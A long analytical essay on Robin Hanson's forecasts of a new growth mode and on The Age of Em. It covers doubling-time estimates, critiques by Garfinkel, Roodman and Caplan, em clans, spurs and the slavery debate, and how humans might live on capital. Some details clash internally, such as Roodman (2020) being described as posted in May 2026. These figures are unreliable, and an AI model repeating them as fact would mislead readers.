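To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed the next jump would resemble an earlier one. He added a mode before hunting, the growth of animal brains, in which the largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years. In the CES version, growth then sped up about 150-fold from brains to hunting, 250-fold from hunting to farming and 140-fold from farming to industry. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

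The sum of four exponentials gives a much wider range, because the unnamed 58-year term splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps of about 15-fold and fourfold. If the next jump is like the first of these, the economy will double every year, and if it is like the second, every four years. If it is like one of the older jumps, the doubling time will be about 0.1 or 0.05 years (a few weeks).

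To estimate when the next growth mode would arrive, Hanson counted how many times world output doubled during each mode before the next one took over. In the CES version, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. It had already doubled more than nine times under industry by 2000, so by this count the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive in 2072. Counting only the growth of each mode's own term while that term is the largest gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

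Hanson's published figures varied by version and method. He announced the idea on a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998). The abstract of the last version makes a more dramatic claim about speed, but more cautiously, saying that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode.

| Version | Next doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing-list announcement, June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
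| 1998 version, as cited in the machine-intelligence paper | one to two years (median) | around 2025 |
| May 2000, sum of four exponentials | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 2032, 2066 or 2162 (a fourth date, 1963, had passed) |
| May 2000, CES | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 2067 to 2120 (1976 and 1996 had passed) |
| Last version | "days, not years" | within a century |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | a week to a month | overdue, or by about 2075 |

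Hanson's 2008 estimate of a doubling time between a week and a month does not quite follow from the numbers printed beside it. He wrote that the economy doubles every 15 years and that a jump like the last two would speed it up between 60- and 250-fold, which gives a doubling time between three weeks and three months. His estimate requires starting instead from the 6.3 years of the CES version, which the article does not mention.

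In the May 2000 version, Hanson sketched what a jump to a 2.3-week doubling time might look like if it began in 2041. Growth that year would be 1.06 times the previous rate, a change hardly anyone would notice. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Even a growth mode that doubled output only every two years would go through twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, in forty years. Hanson thought growth would then reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

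### The forecasts against growth up to 2026

The median projection for 2025 is the easiest to check. Doubling every one to two years means growing 41% to 100% a year. According to Yicai's report on the IMF's October 2026 forecast, the world economy grew 3.5% in 2025 and will grow 3.1% in 2026. At those rates it doubles every 20 to 23 years. The World Bank, which weights countries differently, gives lower figures, 2.9% for 2025 and 2.5% for 2026 (Xinhua, *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct*, 2026).

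The jump has not happened, which is meaningful evidence against the projection but hardly refutes it. Hanson described the uncertainties as large, and a median date leaves a 50% chance that the jump comes later. Someone who began equally confident in this projection and in there never being another jump should now favour "never" by about two to one.

The CES version has done worse at predicting how fast the industrial economy would grow without a new jump. Its published values imply growth of about 5.8% in 2025, with the doubling time down to 12 years and still falling towards 6.3. Actual growth was well below that, and lower than when Hanson wrote. The forecasts of a roughly two-week doubling time all start from the 6.3-year figure. Using 2025's actual doubling time of 20 years instead shrinks the jump from farming to industry to about 45-fold and puts the next doubling time between one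 and five months. Growth would still be astonishingly fast, but the close agreement between the estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "remarkably precise", disappears.

### How much two or three jumps can show

Hanson's method would have done reasonably well in 1700. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by the size of each of the two earlier jumps gives a doubling time of four to six years for the next mode. The industrial economy has taken 15 to 20 years to double, so the forecast would have been three to five times too fast. Someone who expected farming's growth rate to continue would have been wrong by a factor of about fifty. This result is the best argument for taking the pattern seriously, though it benefits from hindsight. Nobody in 1700 had picked out brain size as the mode before hunting, and a list of candidates could easily have included others with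 different growth rates.

Growth in world output has jumped only twice, or three times if the 58-year term is real. Hanson gets one more jump from brain size, which he acknowledged is not a measure of output. With so few cases, the spread between them is a poor guide to how different the next jump could be. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern in their timing or size.

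In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found that most sources for growth before modern times are extremely unreliable. He traced the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in a well-known set of population estimates, which the economist Michael Kremer had used in 1993, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long used the same set, so Hanson's farming mode has the same problem. Growth before farming was clearly far slower than it is today, but it is much harder to establish whether farming societies grew at a steady rate for thousands of years, as a growth mode requires.

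Hanson could explain the jumps only tentatively. A faster way of growing might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or people might stumble on new ways of growing by chance, and a larger economy gives them more chances. He looked for the source of the industrial mode among things that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years before it took over. The number of scientific journals fit, having doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that industry was different because specialists shared knowledge across long distances.

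The same search reveals little about the next mode. Hanson noted that computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades, which would fit a mode with a similar doubling time. But a mode that doubles every two weeks needs less than two years to grow from one dollar to $100 trillion. In the simple sum of exponentials, it could dominate the world economy two years after being too small to find, so failing to find one today is no evidence either way.

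### A single accelerating process

Growth may instead have accelerated all along, without separate modes, in which case the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only the most visible parts of one process. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year.

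Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the most careful version, which he posted as a preprint in May 2026. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the work, he credits Hanson with being the first to study output over such a long period instead of population. Leaving out some details, his equation is

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B

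where s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Each doubling then takes only about two-thirds as long as the one before, and an infinite number of them fit into a finite time. Roodman also adds random shocks at every moment, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole later path. Even so, output almost certainly becomes infinite eventually, with a median date of 2047.

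Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast that output will become infinite. Output could increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it could collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, one reader argued that continuous acceleration deserves more initial confidence than three exponentials because it needs fewer parameters. The commenter also thought three exponentials fitted the period since 1500 badly, the only period for which Garfinkel considers the data reliable. Another reader found sudden changes more believable because there are concrete stories about what caused each revolution. There is little evidence to decide between the two views. Standard estimates show faster growth between AD 1 and 1500 than in the ten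 thousand years before, which would favour acceleration, but an error of a factor of 1.5 in the estimated population for AD 1 could account for the difference.

Recent growth fits Roodman's model as poorly as it fits Hanson's. Without shocks, output in Roodman's model would reach infinity 28 years after 2019 only if it had been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting from the 2025 growth rate, the same equation has output reaching infinity in about 53 years.

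The slowdown has a plausible explanation. Past acceleration is usually explained by a loop in which people have ideas, ideas raise output, and more output supports more people, who have more ideas. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Machine workers could restore the link between output and population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise notes that human fertility might not limit growth once machines can replace human labour. If this explanation is right, the long-run record is better evidence for Hanson's growth model than his growth modes are, because it points to a mechanism in the model.

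Garfinkel doubts both that growth accelerated smoothly and that this history suggests another speed-up. He found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy before the twentieth century. A one-off transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well. Proportional growth would require a B of 1, whereas Roodman estimates 0.55, so evidence against it does not necessarily count against his weaker claim. But if the industrial revolution was a one-off, the past gives much less reason to expect another speed-up.

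Past jumps in growth still provide some evidence for another. A later web version of the Open Philanthropy report argues that people who distrust every detailed model of long-run growth still know that growth has increased greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase. The historical record seems to support little more than that. It is a good answer to anyone who dismisses fast growth outright, which is why Hanson originally cited it, but it does not support a particular doubling time.

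### The one-month economy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson nevertheless needed a specific doubling time, because much of the book depends on how fast the emulation economy grows. He chose one month. The growth modes were one of his two reasons, though he admitted they were "only a weak clue".

Hanson's other support was how quickly machines can copy themselves. Caplan's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes passages in which Hanson describes 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week. If it took ten times as long, the printer would need about five weeks. Hanson concluded that existing manufacturing technology could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

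The conclusion depends almost entirely on the parts the printer cannot make. Motors and electronics come from long supply chains, and a chip factory takes years to build. An economy that doubles every month has to double all of these in a month, along with its mines, power stations and buildings. Fast printing speeds up only one step, and the slowest necessary step limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

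Caplan made a similar objection. He called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" and wrote that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce resources, stand in its way. He gave the growth-modes argument no weight. He argued that almost all fantastic claims are false, so this one starts with a probability near zero, and two flimsy arguments cannot raise it much. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate.

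Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan's reasoning would also have ruled out farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. Regulation might delay the em economy too, and his book was about what would happen afterwards. He doubted that every obstacle could last for ever, because removing them might let one city or nation quickly dominate the world. He also thought Caplan's near-zero probability came from intuition instead of analysis, and suspected that Caplan would have dismissed manned flight in 1850 or space flight in 1900 just as readily.

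Hanson is right that a general appeal to bottlenecks proves too much. But flight and space travel were chosen as examples because they succeeded, so they do not show how often such forecasts come true. His reply also defends the possibility of a large jump more than it defends a doubling time of one month. The obstacles might eventually be overcome, but not fast enough for the economy to double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year.

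Hanson's own growth model gives results far from both positions. In it, the growth rate nearly quadruples even if computer prices halve only once every ten years, so the rate could stay within Caplan's limit of a doubling only if prices were almost constant or if bottlenecks that the model leaves out slowed growth. With the model's original product shares, the economy would double every month only if computer prices halved about every five weeks.

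## How an economy of emulated workers would be organised

Most of *The Age of Em* is about how people would live and work in an economy that doubles every month. Hanson tries to work out who the ems would be, how fast they would think, how long each copy would last and where they would live.

### Hanson's method

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, then asks what standard results in economics, physics and other sciences imply about a world with them. He adopts whichever answer looks most likely, and when several look about equally likely, he tends to pick the one that is easiest to analyse. He then combines the answers into a single scenario. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that he describes the new era after it has settled down because that should be easier to understand than the transition. He likened this kind of simplification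 to looking for lost keys under a lamppost.

The scenario requires emulation to arrive well before other forms of human-level AI. Hanson expected AI research to be less than halfway to human level when the first ems appeared, based on its pace when he was writing. AI has since advanced much faster, so the assumption that emulation comes first is now his weakest. He also assumes that engineers can copy a brain and change its speed but can hardly redesign it, and that competition is strong and regulation is light.

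Bayesian Investor's *Book review* presents the assumptions about AI and redesign as the most doubtful. Both depend on brains remaining too complicated to understand. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *My Caplan Turing Test* doubted that brains would remain so, because emulation makes it easy for a researcher to change an em's brain, watch what happens and then undo the change.

Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures where his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of all futures. Anders Sandberg warns in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to be true. In the Fitch interview, Hanson defends his details by saying that he almost never builds one guess on several others, so readers can reject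 many of them and keep the rest.

### Clans

Since copies of one worker can fill any number of jobs, workers compete fiercely when wages are close to the cost of running them. If one programmer does 5% more work than another on the same hardware, her copies can undercut his in every job. Hanson told Gizmodo that small gains in efficiency would therefore displace more rivals than they do now. In the book he expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, and in the Fitch interview he spoke of a few hundred.

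The first ems would be copies of people at the peak of their careers in occupations with many customers, such as law and software engineering, because a company that had just spent billions on the technology would want workers it could rent out immediately. Familiarity with the human world would soon matter less than the ability to adapt to the em world, so companies would turn to promising children. Since early scans would probably destroy the original brain, Hanson foresees companies asking parents to let them destructively scan a child.

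Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects its members to trust each other more than identical twins do, so the clan would borrow money, accept legal liability, negotiate with employers and take part in politics on their behalf. It could also coach its members, using statistics on how similar copies had fared. To preserve trust, clans would try to stop members from competing with each other, and might keep them from meeting.

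Copying would also cause problems for democracy, because under a rule of one em, one vote, a clan could gain power by making many cheap, slow copies. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed instead would be feasible, although it would require intrusive monitoring.

### Speed

A brain model can run faster on more processors because many parts of a brain work at the same time. Hanson estimates that doubling an em's speed doubles the cost of running it, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He expects minds slower or faster than this to be too expensive for what they can do.

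Robin Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a person. One advantage of this speed is that an em could keep the same job for a whole career. If the economy doubles every month, a forty-year career at human speed spans 480 doublings, and few skills would stay useful for that long. At a thousand times human speed, the same career takes about two weeks. Managers would also choose to be fast, so that each could coordinate more workers.

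Retired ems would run more slowly to save money. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes an em that costs $100 a year to run at human speed and has only $10 in savings. At 1% interest, the savings earn 10 cents a year, enough to run the em at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. But Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it, and in two years this retiree would experience less than 18 hours.

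### Short-lived copies and long hours

Hanson expects copies that exist for a single task, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. A spur starts out rested, does its task, and then ends or retires to run at a very slow speed. Because a spur needs no hardware for time off, he estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Spurs would halve the cost if other ems work 12 hours a day, as he thinks many would.

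The disadvantage is that the original learns nothing from the work. Spurs therefore suit tasks that are not worth remembering or that someone would prefer to keep secret. A therapist's spur, for example, could listen to a client and then end without being able to tell anyone. The Fitch interview also describes a plumber who makes a hundred spurs for the day's jobs, of which only the one that has the most constructive day carries on.

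Hanson expects many spurs to last about an hour. He cites research showing that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it at about 1% a minute, so a person needs a break of about six minutes after an hour's work. An employer of ems could instead end the tired spur and start a fresh one.

Ems that persist from day to day would work long hours because their wages would barely cover their running costs, and because employers would prefer to copy people who like working. Slate Star Codex describes a way to make this more bearable. One em takes a holiday every day, and each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, even though 99.9% of the ems are at work at any moment.

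### A task with a deadline

Suppose a legal case needs 1,200 hours of work and is due in 100 hours. For illustration, an em costs $1 an hour to run at human speed and works 12 of every 24 hours it experiences. One em could do all the work by running at 24 times human speed, which would let it experience 100 days before the deadline. At $24 an hour, this would cost $2,400. Twenty-four ems at human speed could each work 50 hours in the same period, also for a total of $2,400. As long as cost is proportional to speed, hardware costs give no reason to prefer one fast em to several slow ones.

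The choice depends on how the work divides. Suppose 300 of the hours form a chain in which each step depends on the one before. The chain takes at least 300 hours at human speed, however many ems share the case. The other 900 hours are separate jobs that spurs can do in a day.

| Arrangement | Hardware cost | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| One em at 24 times human speed | $2,400 | 100 hours |
| 24 ems at human speed | $2,400 | at least 300 hours |
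| 100 spurs at human speed | $1,200 | at least 300 hours |
| One em at 12 times human speed, then 75 spurs at human speed | $1,500 | 62 hours |

The cheapest way to meet the deadline is to combine the two. A fast em works through the chain in 50 hours, and 75 rested copies, who already know the case, finish the rest in another 12. These figures leave out the time it takes to combine the copies' results. Hanson thinks rivals racing to finish first might run at close to the maximum speed.

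### Cities

Fast ems have to be close together to talk naturally. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, this feels like a tenth of a second, which is about the longest delay a natural conversation allows. Hanson therefore puts the distance limit for such ems at 15 kilometres. By the same calculation, the limit is 15,000 kilometres at human speed and 15 metres at a million times human speed.

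Hanson expects most ems to live in a few very large, dense cities. Traffic makes large cities less attractive today, but most ems could avoid it because they could meet anyone in their city through virtual reality without moving their hardware. Cooling pipes would fill about half of the space in these cities.

Caplan objected that virtual beings would have few social reasons to live near each other. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that virtual meetings are a nearly perfect substitute for real ones, at least over short distances, and that perhaps 20% of ems would do physical work. The reply is convincing if most ems are fast. But ems running at human speed could talk comfortably across most of the planet, so the case for dense cities would be much weaker.

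### Whether ems would be slaves

Caplan's main objection is that Hanson reasons by analogy with ordinary people, even though employers would copy only a few people. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan asks why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" people, who serve their employers without complaint.

In a later post on Bet On It, Caplan argues that most ems would also effectively be slaves. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them, and the humans who controlled the first ems could treat them however they liked. In his view, an owner's only selfish reason to treat workers better is not knowing what each of them can do. His example, on Econlib (2016), is an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output and then has to kill 90% of them.

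Copying would remove this difficulty. An employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved and demand the same from every other copy. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan added that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. He doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.

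Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. By Hanson's count, Caplan disagreed with 12 of the 19 claims he had properly assessed. Six of these disagreements came from his view that ems would be like robots, and two from his view that they would own nothing.

Hanson's first answer, in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, draws on the history of slavery. Owners relied on pain and close control mainly for simple work such as rowing, mining and picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs had more freedom in how they worked, often kept some of what they earned, and might eventually buy their freedom. Hanson also wrote that slaves were usually a minority, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen's *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) corrected the figure for the South, where the share ranged from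 about 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina.

These percentages are weak evidence about ems in any case. According to Hanson, most slaves in history were captured in war, and raising slaves from birth usually took too long to be profitable. Neither limit applies to ems, and Hanson acknowledges that copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector of the economy.

Hanson's argument about motivation is stronger. In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a boss who can watch every rower and whip anyone who slacks. A boss who sees only the ship's speed has to punish the whole crew or nobody. A boss who knows only how long the voyage took cannot tell laziness from bad weather, so even severe punishment may achieve little. Hanson thinks modern jobs have become harder to judge in this way. Workers know things their bosses do not, and resentful workers can do damage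 that nobody notices. Testing copies would show what a worker can generally do, but not whether that worker made the right decision in a particular situation.

Hanson thinks the best guide to what emulated workers would be like is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are neither docile nor motivated with pain. Caplan answers that free workers can quit, and points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and quickly built him a bomb while fearing for their lives.

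Slavery would also be less profitable when wages are low, since an owner gains only what an em earns above its running cost. In a comment under Bayesian Investor's review, a commenter who is evidently Hanson guesses that wages would typically be about 10% above subsistence. At that margin, slavery would become unprofitable if it made an em about 9% less productive. In the early years, when wages might still be four times the running cost, productivity would have to fall by 75%. Hanson argues that ems would be protected in that period because the first ones would be well-paid volunteers from a world that bans slavery, and they would not expect to become slaves.

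In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson sees a deeper disagreement with Caplan about whether competition turns workers into docile slaves unless moral feelings prevent it. For Caplan to be right, people must feel so little sympathy for emulated workers that the law leaves them unprotected. Employers must also be able to judge complex work accurately, and docile minds must be about as good at that work as independent ones. Hanson's view requires that work in most jobs remain hard to judge, and that the terms the first volunteers accepted still apply to copies made much later.

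Hanson's own predictions about spurs weaken his case. He expects spurs to do most of the work, and if a hundred identical copies spend an hour on similar tasks, their employer can easily compare them. But the employer would also have less need for threats because, as a commenter on the oarsman post pointed out, it could keep copying whichever ems did best in that environment.

Hanson also conceded more about docility to Fitch than to Caplan. He said large organisations already reward conformity more than creativity, and the trend would plausibly continue among ems. Conformist ems could still have friends, quarrels and marriages, so they would be far from Caplan's robots. But the concession is hard to reconcile with the argument that employers would want creative people who take the initiative.

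### Farrell's objections

The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing in Washington Monthly, doubts Hanson's assumption that competition quickly leads to efficient arrangements. Farrell thinks firms come to resemble each other at least as much through politics and people's preference for others like themselves as through finding what works best. As an example of how the assumption can mislead a forecaster, Slate Star Codex cites the engineer John Watkins, who predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q, apparently because they were inefficient. A reviewer for Computational Complexity (2016) similarly thought that Hanson expects ems to be more rational than the humans they copy.

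Copying partly answers this objection. A better worker can spread through the economy quickly because employers only have to copy her, but laws and forms of government spread more slowly because many people have to agree to change them. Farrell's objection is therefore more of a problem for Hanson's predictions about new institutions, such as governments that use betting markets to guide decisions, than for his predictions about clans and spurs.

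Farrell also could not find a consistent answer to whether ems are free. Sometimes Hanson seems to suggest that ems could tell if someone had enslaved them and would refuse to cooperate, which would push the economy towards free markets. At other times he seems to think that whether they are free makes little difference. This is probably true for speeds, spurs and cities, which depend mainly on costs, but it matters a great deal for savings, retirement, marriage and clan politics, because a slave's owner could decide all of these. As an alternative, Farrell recommends the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which the technology that creates emulated minds can also reshape and break them, and its owners have built vast hierarchies of exploitation.

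### Copies that act as one

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) raises the possibility that groups of ems would compete, instead of individuals. Shulman calls a group of related ems a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Members might accept deletion because they do not regard it as death while similar copies survive, or because, like some soldiers, they care more about a cause than about their own survival.

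This would make the group more productive. It could save an em at its most productive and use a fresh copy from that moment for every short task, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold. The group could also test teaching methods or changes to the brain software on thousands or even millions of copies, keep the best results and delete the rest. If such experiments worked, they would undermine Hanson's assumption that nobody can do much to redesign an em. Shulman argues that in a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems for computers and eventually make up most of the population.

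An economy like this would still be competitive, but members would not bargain with their own group, which could get them to work without wages or threats, so much of the dispute about slavery would no longer apply. War could also become more likely. Shulman imagines a first strike that completely destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could soon replace.

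Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that both evolution and human organisations achieve much stronger loyalty on a small scale than on a large one. He thinks property, contracts and trade can provide most of the same benefits, because an em can agree before it is copied what resources each copy will have and when its life will end. He suspects that making minds more loyal would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. He concludes that em organisations might be at most somewhat larger than today's.

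Hanson and Shulman disagree less than this exchange suggests. Hanson's clans already borrow and negotiate as units, and his spurs accept that they will end. The two disagree mainly about how long copies would keep wanting the same things. A spur that lasts an hour has little time to develop aims of its own, so Shulman's argument fits most workers in Hanson's economy. Hanson's reply works better for long-lived ems who adapt to particular jobs, since their aims have time to diverge.

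## What people would live on once machines set the wage

*The Age of Em* is mostly about the ems and says little about the people they would put out of work. In an interview on the website of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that all humans would quickly have to retire, but that "collectively" they would be rich and get richer fast. That does not show how the wealth would be divided among them.

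In Hanson's growth model, once machines can do people's work, wages fall with the price of computers while income from ownership rises. The machines' earnings go to their owners, or to lenders as repayments from machines that borrowed to pay for their own hardware. Hanson therefore noted that human income per head could rise rapidly while wages collapsed, if people kept a constant fraction of all capital.

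### Three people on the 45% growth path

Suppose three people each have an income of $60,000 when machine labour takes over. One has only a wage, one has only capital, and the third gets $50,000 from wages and $10,000 from capital. The economy then grows at 45% a year, as in Hanson's main example, and computer prices halve every two years. The interest rate is constant, there are no taxes, and the two people with capital each keep a fixed fraction of all capital.

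| Source of income | At the start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage only | $60,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Mostly wage, some capital | $60,000 | $50,000 | $73,000 |
| Capital only | $60,000 | $148,000 | $363,000 |

In four years the wage falls to a quarter of its starting level, while income from a fixed fraction of capital grows about sixfold. The person with both kinds of income is worse off at first, with their total falling from $60,000 to about $49,000 after 20 months and recovering a little over three years from the start. Anyone who starts with at least 44% of their income from capital avoids a fall, and someone who starts with 13% breaks even after four years.

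### Owning something when the change comes

Hanson thought people would not need to own much. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the wealth of those who own real estate, or businesses that build or supply machines, would grow about as fast as the economy, and that any small part of this wealth should let humans live comfortably. High interest rates support the claim because they reduce the savings a person needs for a given income. Receiving $30,000 a year takes $600,000 at 5% interest, but only $64,000 at 47%, the rate calculated earlier for fairly patient investors on this growth path.

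But many people do not have even $64,000. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, and might starve without charity or insurance. He told Gizmodo that people without other assets "may or may not" get charity from other humans. Education counts as capital in Hanson's model, but people cannot sell it, and it pays only while someone will hire them.

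Caplan summed up the hopeful view on Econlib as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, the economist who thought growing populations made people richer. In this view, people would prosper because they owned land, capital and vast numbers of robots. A commenter replied that most people own none of these things.

Another commenter brought up the cost of land, since people would still need somewhere to live even if factories could make food without farms. In the example, if rents rose as fast as output, a tenant's annual rent would go from $12,000 to about $73,000 in four years, nearly five times the wage by then. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while, so rents outside those cities might rise much less.

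### Keeping a share

People who want to keep a fixed fraction of a fast-growing economy must save a great deal. If the economy grows at 45% and factories return 47%, a factory owner must reinvest $45 of every $47 to keep the same share. Of a $60,000 income, that leaves about $2,600 to spend. A landowner, by contrast, can spend all the rent and still own the same fraction of the land, because nobody can make more of it.

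Factory owners could still do very well with a shrinking share of the economy. Someone who reinvests half of the return has $30,000 to spend at the start and $77,000 after four years, although their share has fallen by more than half. Hanson's condition is therefore stricter than a comfortable life requires. It matters more for influence, since people who spend most of their returns would soon own very little of the economy.

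Caplan thought Hanson was wrong to call such people marginalised. He argued in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that nobody would use that word for foragers and subsistence farmers if they owned 90% of today's financial assets and housing. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had used it because audiences complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while.

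### Jobs that pay because a person does them

People without capital could still earn a good wage if customers insisted on human workers. Hanson gives the example of rich people who want real humans to serve and entertain them, and he told Gizmodo that human servants could become status symbols.

In the variation of Hanson's model where such services keep a 5% share of output, the economy grows 31% a year instead of 45%. The person with only a wage would see it fall to about $25,000 after two and a half years and recover to $39,000 after four, compared with $15,000 in the original example. It would pass $60,000 about a year and a half later. The person with only capital would have $208,000 after four years instead of $363,000. (Wages also rise in Nordhaus's later model, but there it is because machines replace people less than perfectly.)

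The 5% share is demanding because it is a share of all output, which includes investment as well as consumer spending. With the investors described earlier, about two-thirds of output would go into new machines, factories and other capital, which can be built without human service. Consumers would therefore have to spend about a sixth of their budgets on human service, and keep doing so as they became many times richer. That is possible if human service is a luxury that signals status, but the wages of people without capital would then depend on what the owners of capital found fashionable.

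### Humans as retirees

Living on income from ownership also requires secure property rights. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans would become the retirees of the new world. They would start out owning everything from which the em economy grew. Workers today do not kill retirees and take their property, partly because this would threaten legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because they have retired friends and relatives. Ems might hold back for similar reasons, since they would have similarly vulnerable retirees of their own.

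Hanson had made a related argument in IEEE Spectrum that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate humans, because wars mostly happen between separate nations and ethnic groups. In his example, tall people do not fear that short people will murder them in their sleep, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. This argument fits poorly with his later book, where humans live far from the em cities and do hardly any work alongside ems. Humans and ems would share a financial system but otherwise look much more like two separate peoples.

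Caplan's objection in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* is about time. Ems think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations pass in a year, the chance that it happens within the year is

1 − 0.995^100 = 39%

or roughly 40%. Over two years it is 63%. A hundred generations is a high count for ems who run at a thousand times human speed. They would experience 1,000 years, which is forty generations of 25 years, and the risk would be 18%. That is still alarming for someone who depends on investments to stay alive.

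Hanson replied that Caplan had mistaken a reasonable hope for a guarantee, and that he himself could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era. He did not dispute the arithmetic. Caplan then asked him whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why.

One possible answer is that the calculation treats each generation's risk as independent. Suppose instead that in one of every two hundred possible futures the first generation takes everything, and in all the others no generation ever does. The risk is still 0.5% for the first generation, but it is also only 0.5% for the whole year. In a less extreme case, half of all futures are safe and the other half carry a 1% risk per generation, which makes the risk for the year 32%. Successive generations would probably share many laws, institutions and clans, so their choices would be far from independent.

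The risk may also depend partly on calendar time instead of em generations, because seizing and defending land or power stations requires physical action, which faster thinking can speed up only so much. But the risk could grow as ems lost their ties to living humans. Caplan's 40% is therefore not a forecast. He did not offer it as one, because he expected employers to select docile ems who would pose no serious threat. He showed, however, that a risk can look negligible per generation and still be large over a human lifetime, and Hanson never gave a reason to think the risk per generation would be smaller than half a percent.

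### When falling wages reduce saving

Two formal models from the same years give much less reason to hope that people could live on what they own. In both, people acquire capital by saving from their wages, so a fall in wages leaves later generations with less capital.

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, describe an economy where everyone lives for two periods. The young do unskilled work. They spend half of their wage and save the rest, which they invest in machines and in their own skills. When they are old, they live on what these earn and leave nothing to their children. Output is

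Q = 10 · N^0.6 · S^0.4, where N = L + u · M

S is skilled labour, L is unskilled labour, M is the number of machines and u is the productivity of each machine. Sachs and Kotlikoff give both exponents as 0.5, but their results require 0.6 and 0.4. Machines can fully replace unskilled workers, while skilled workers complement both. Machines then unexpectedly become ten times as productive.

| | Before | When machines improve | One generation later | Two generations later |
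|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skilled labour | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| Lifetime wellbeing of those now young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

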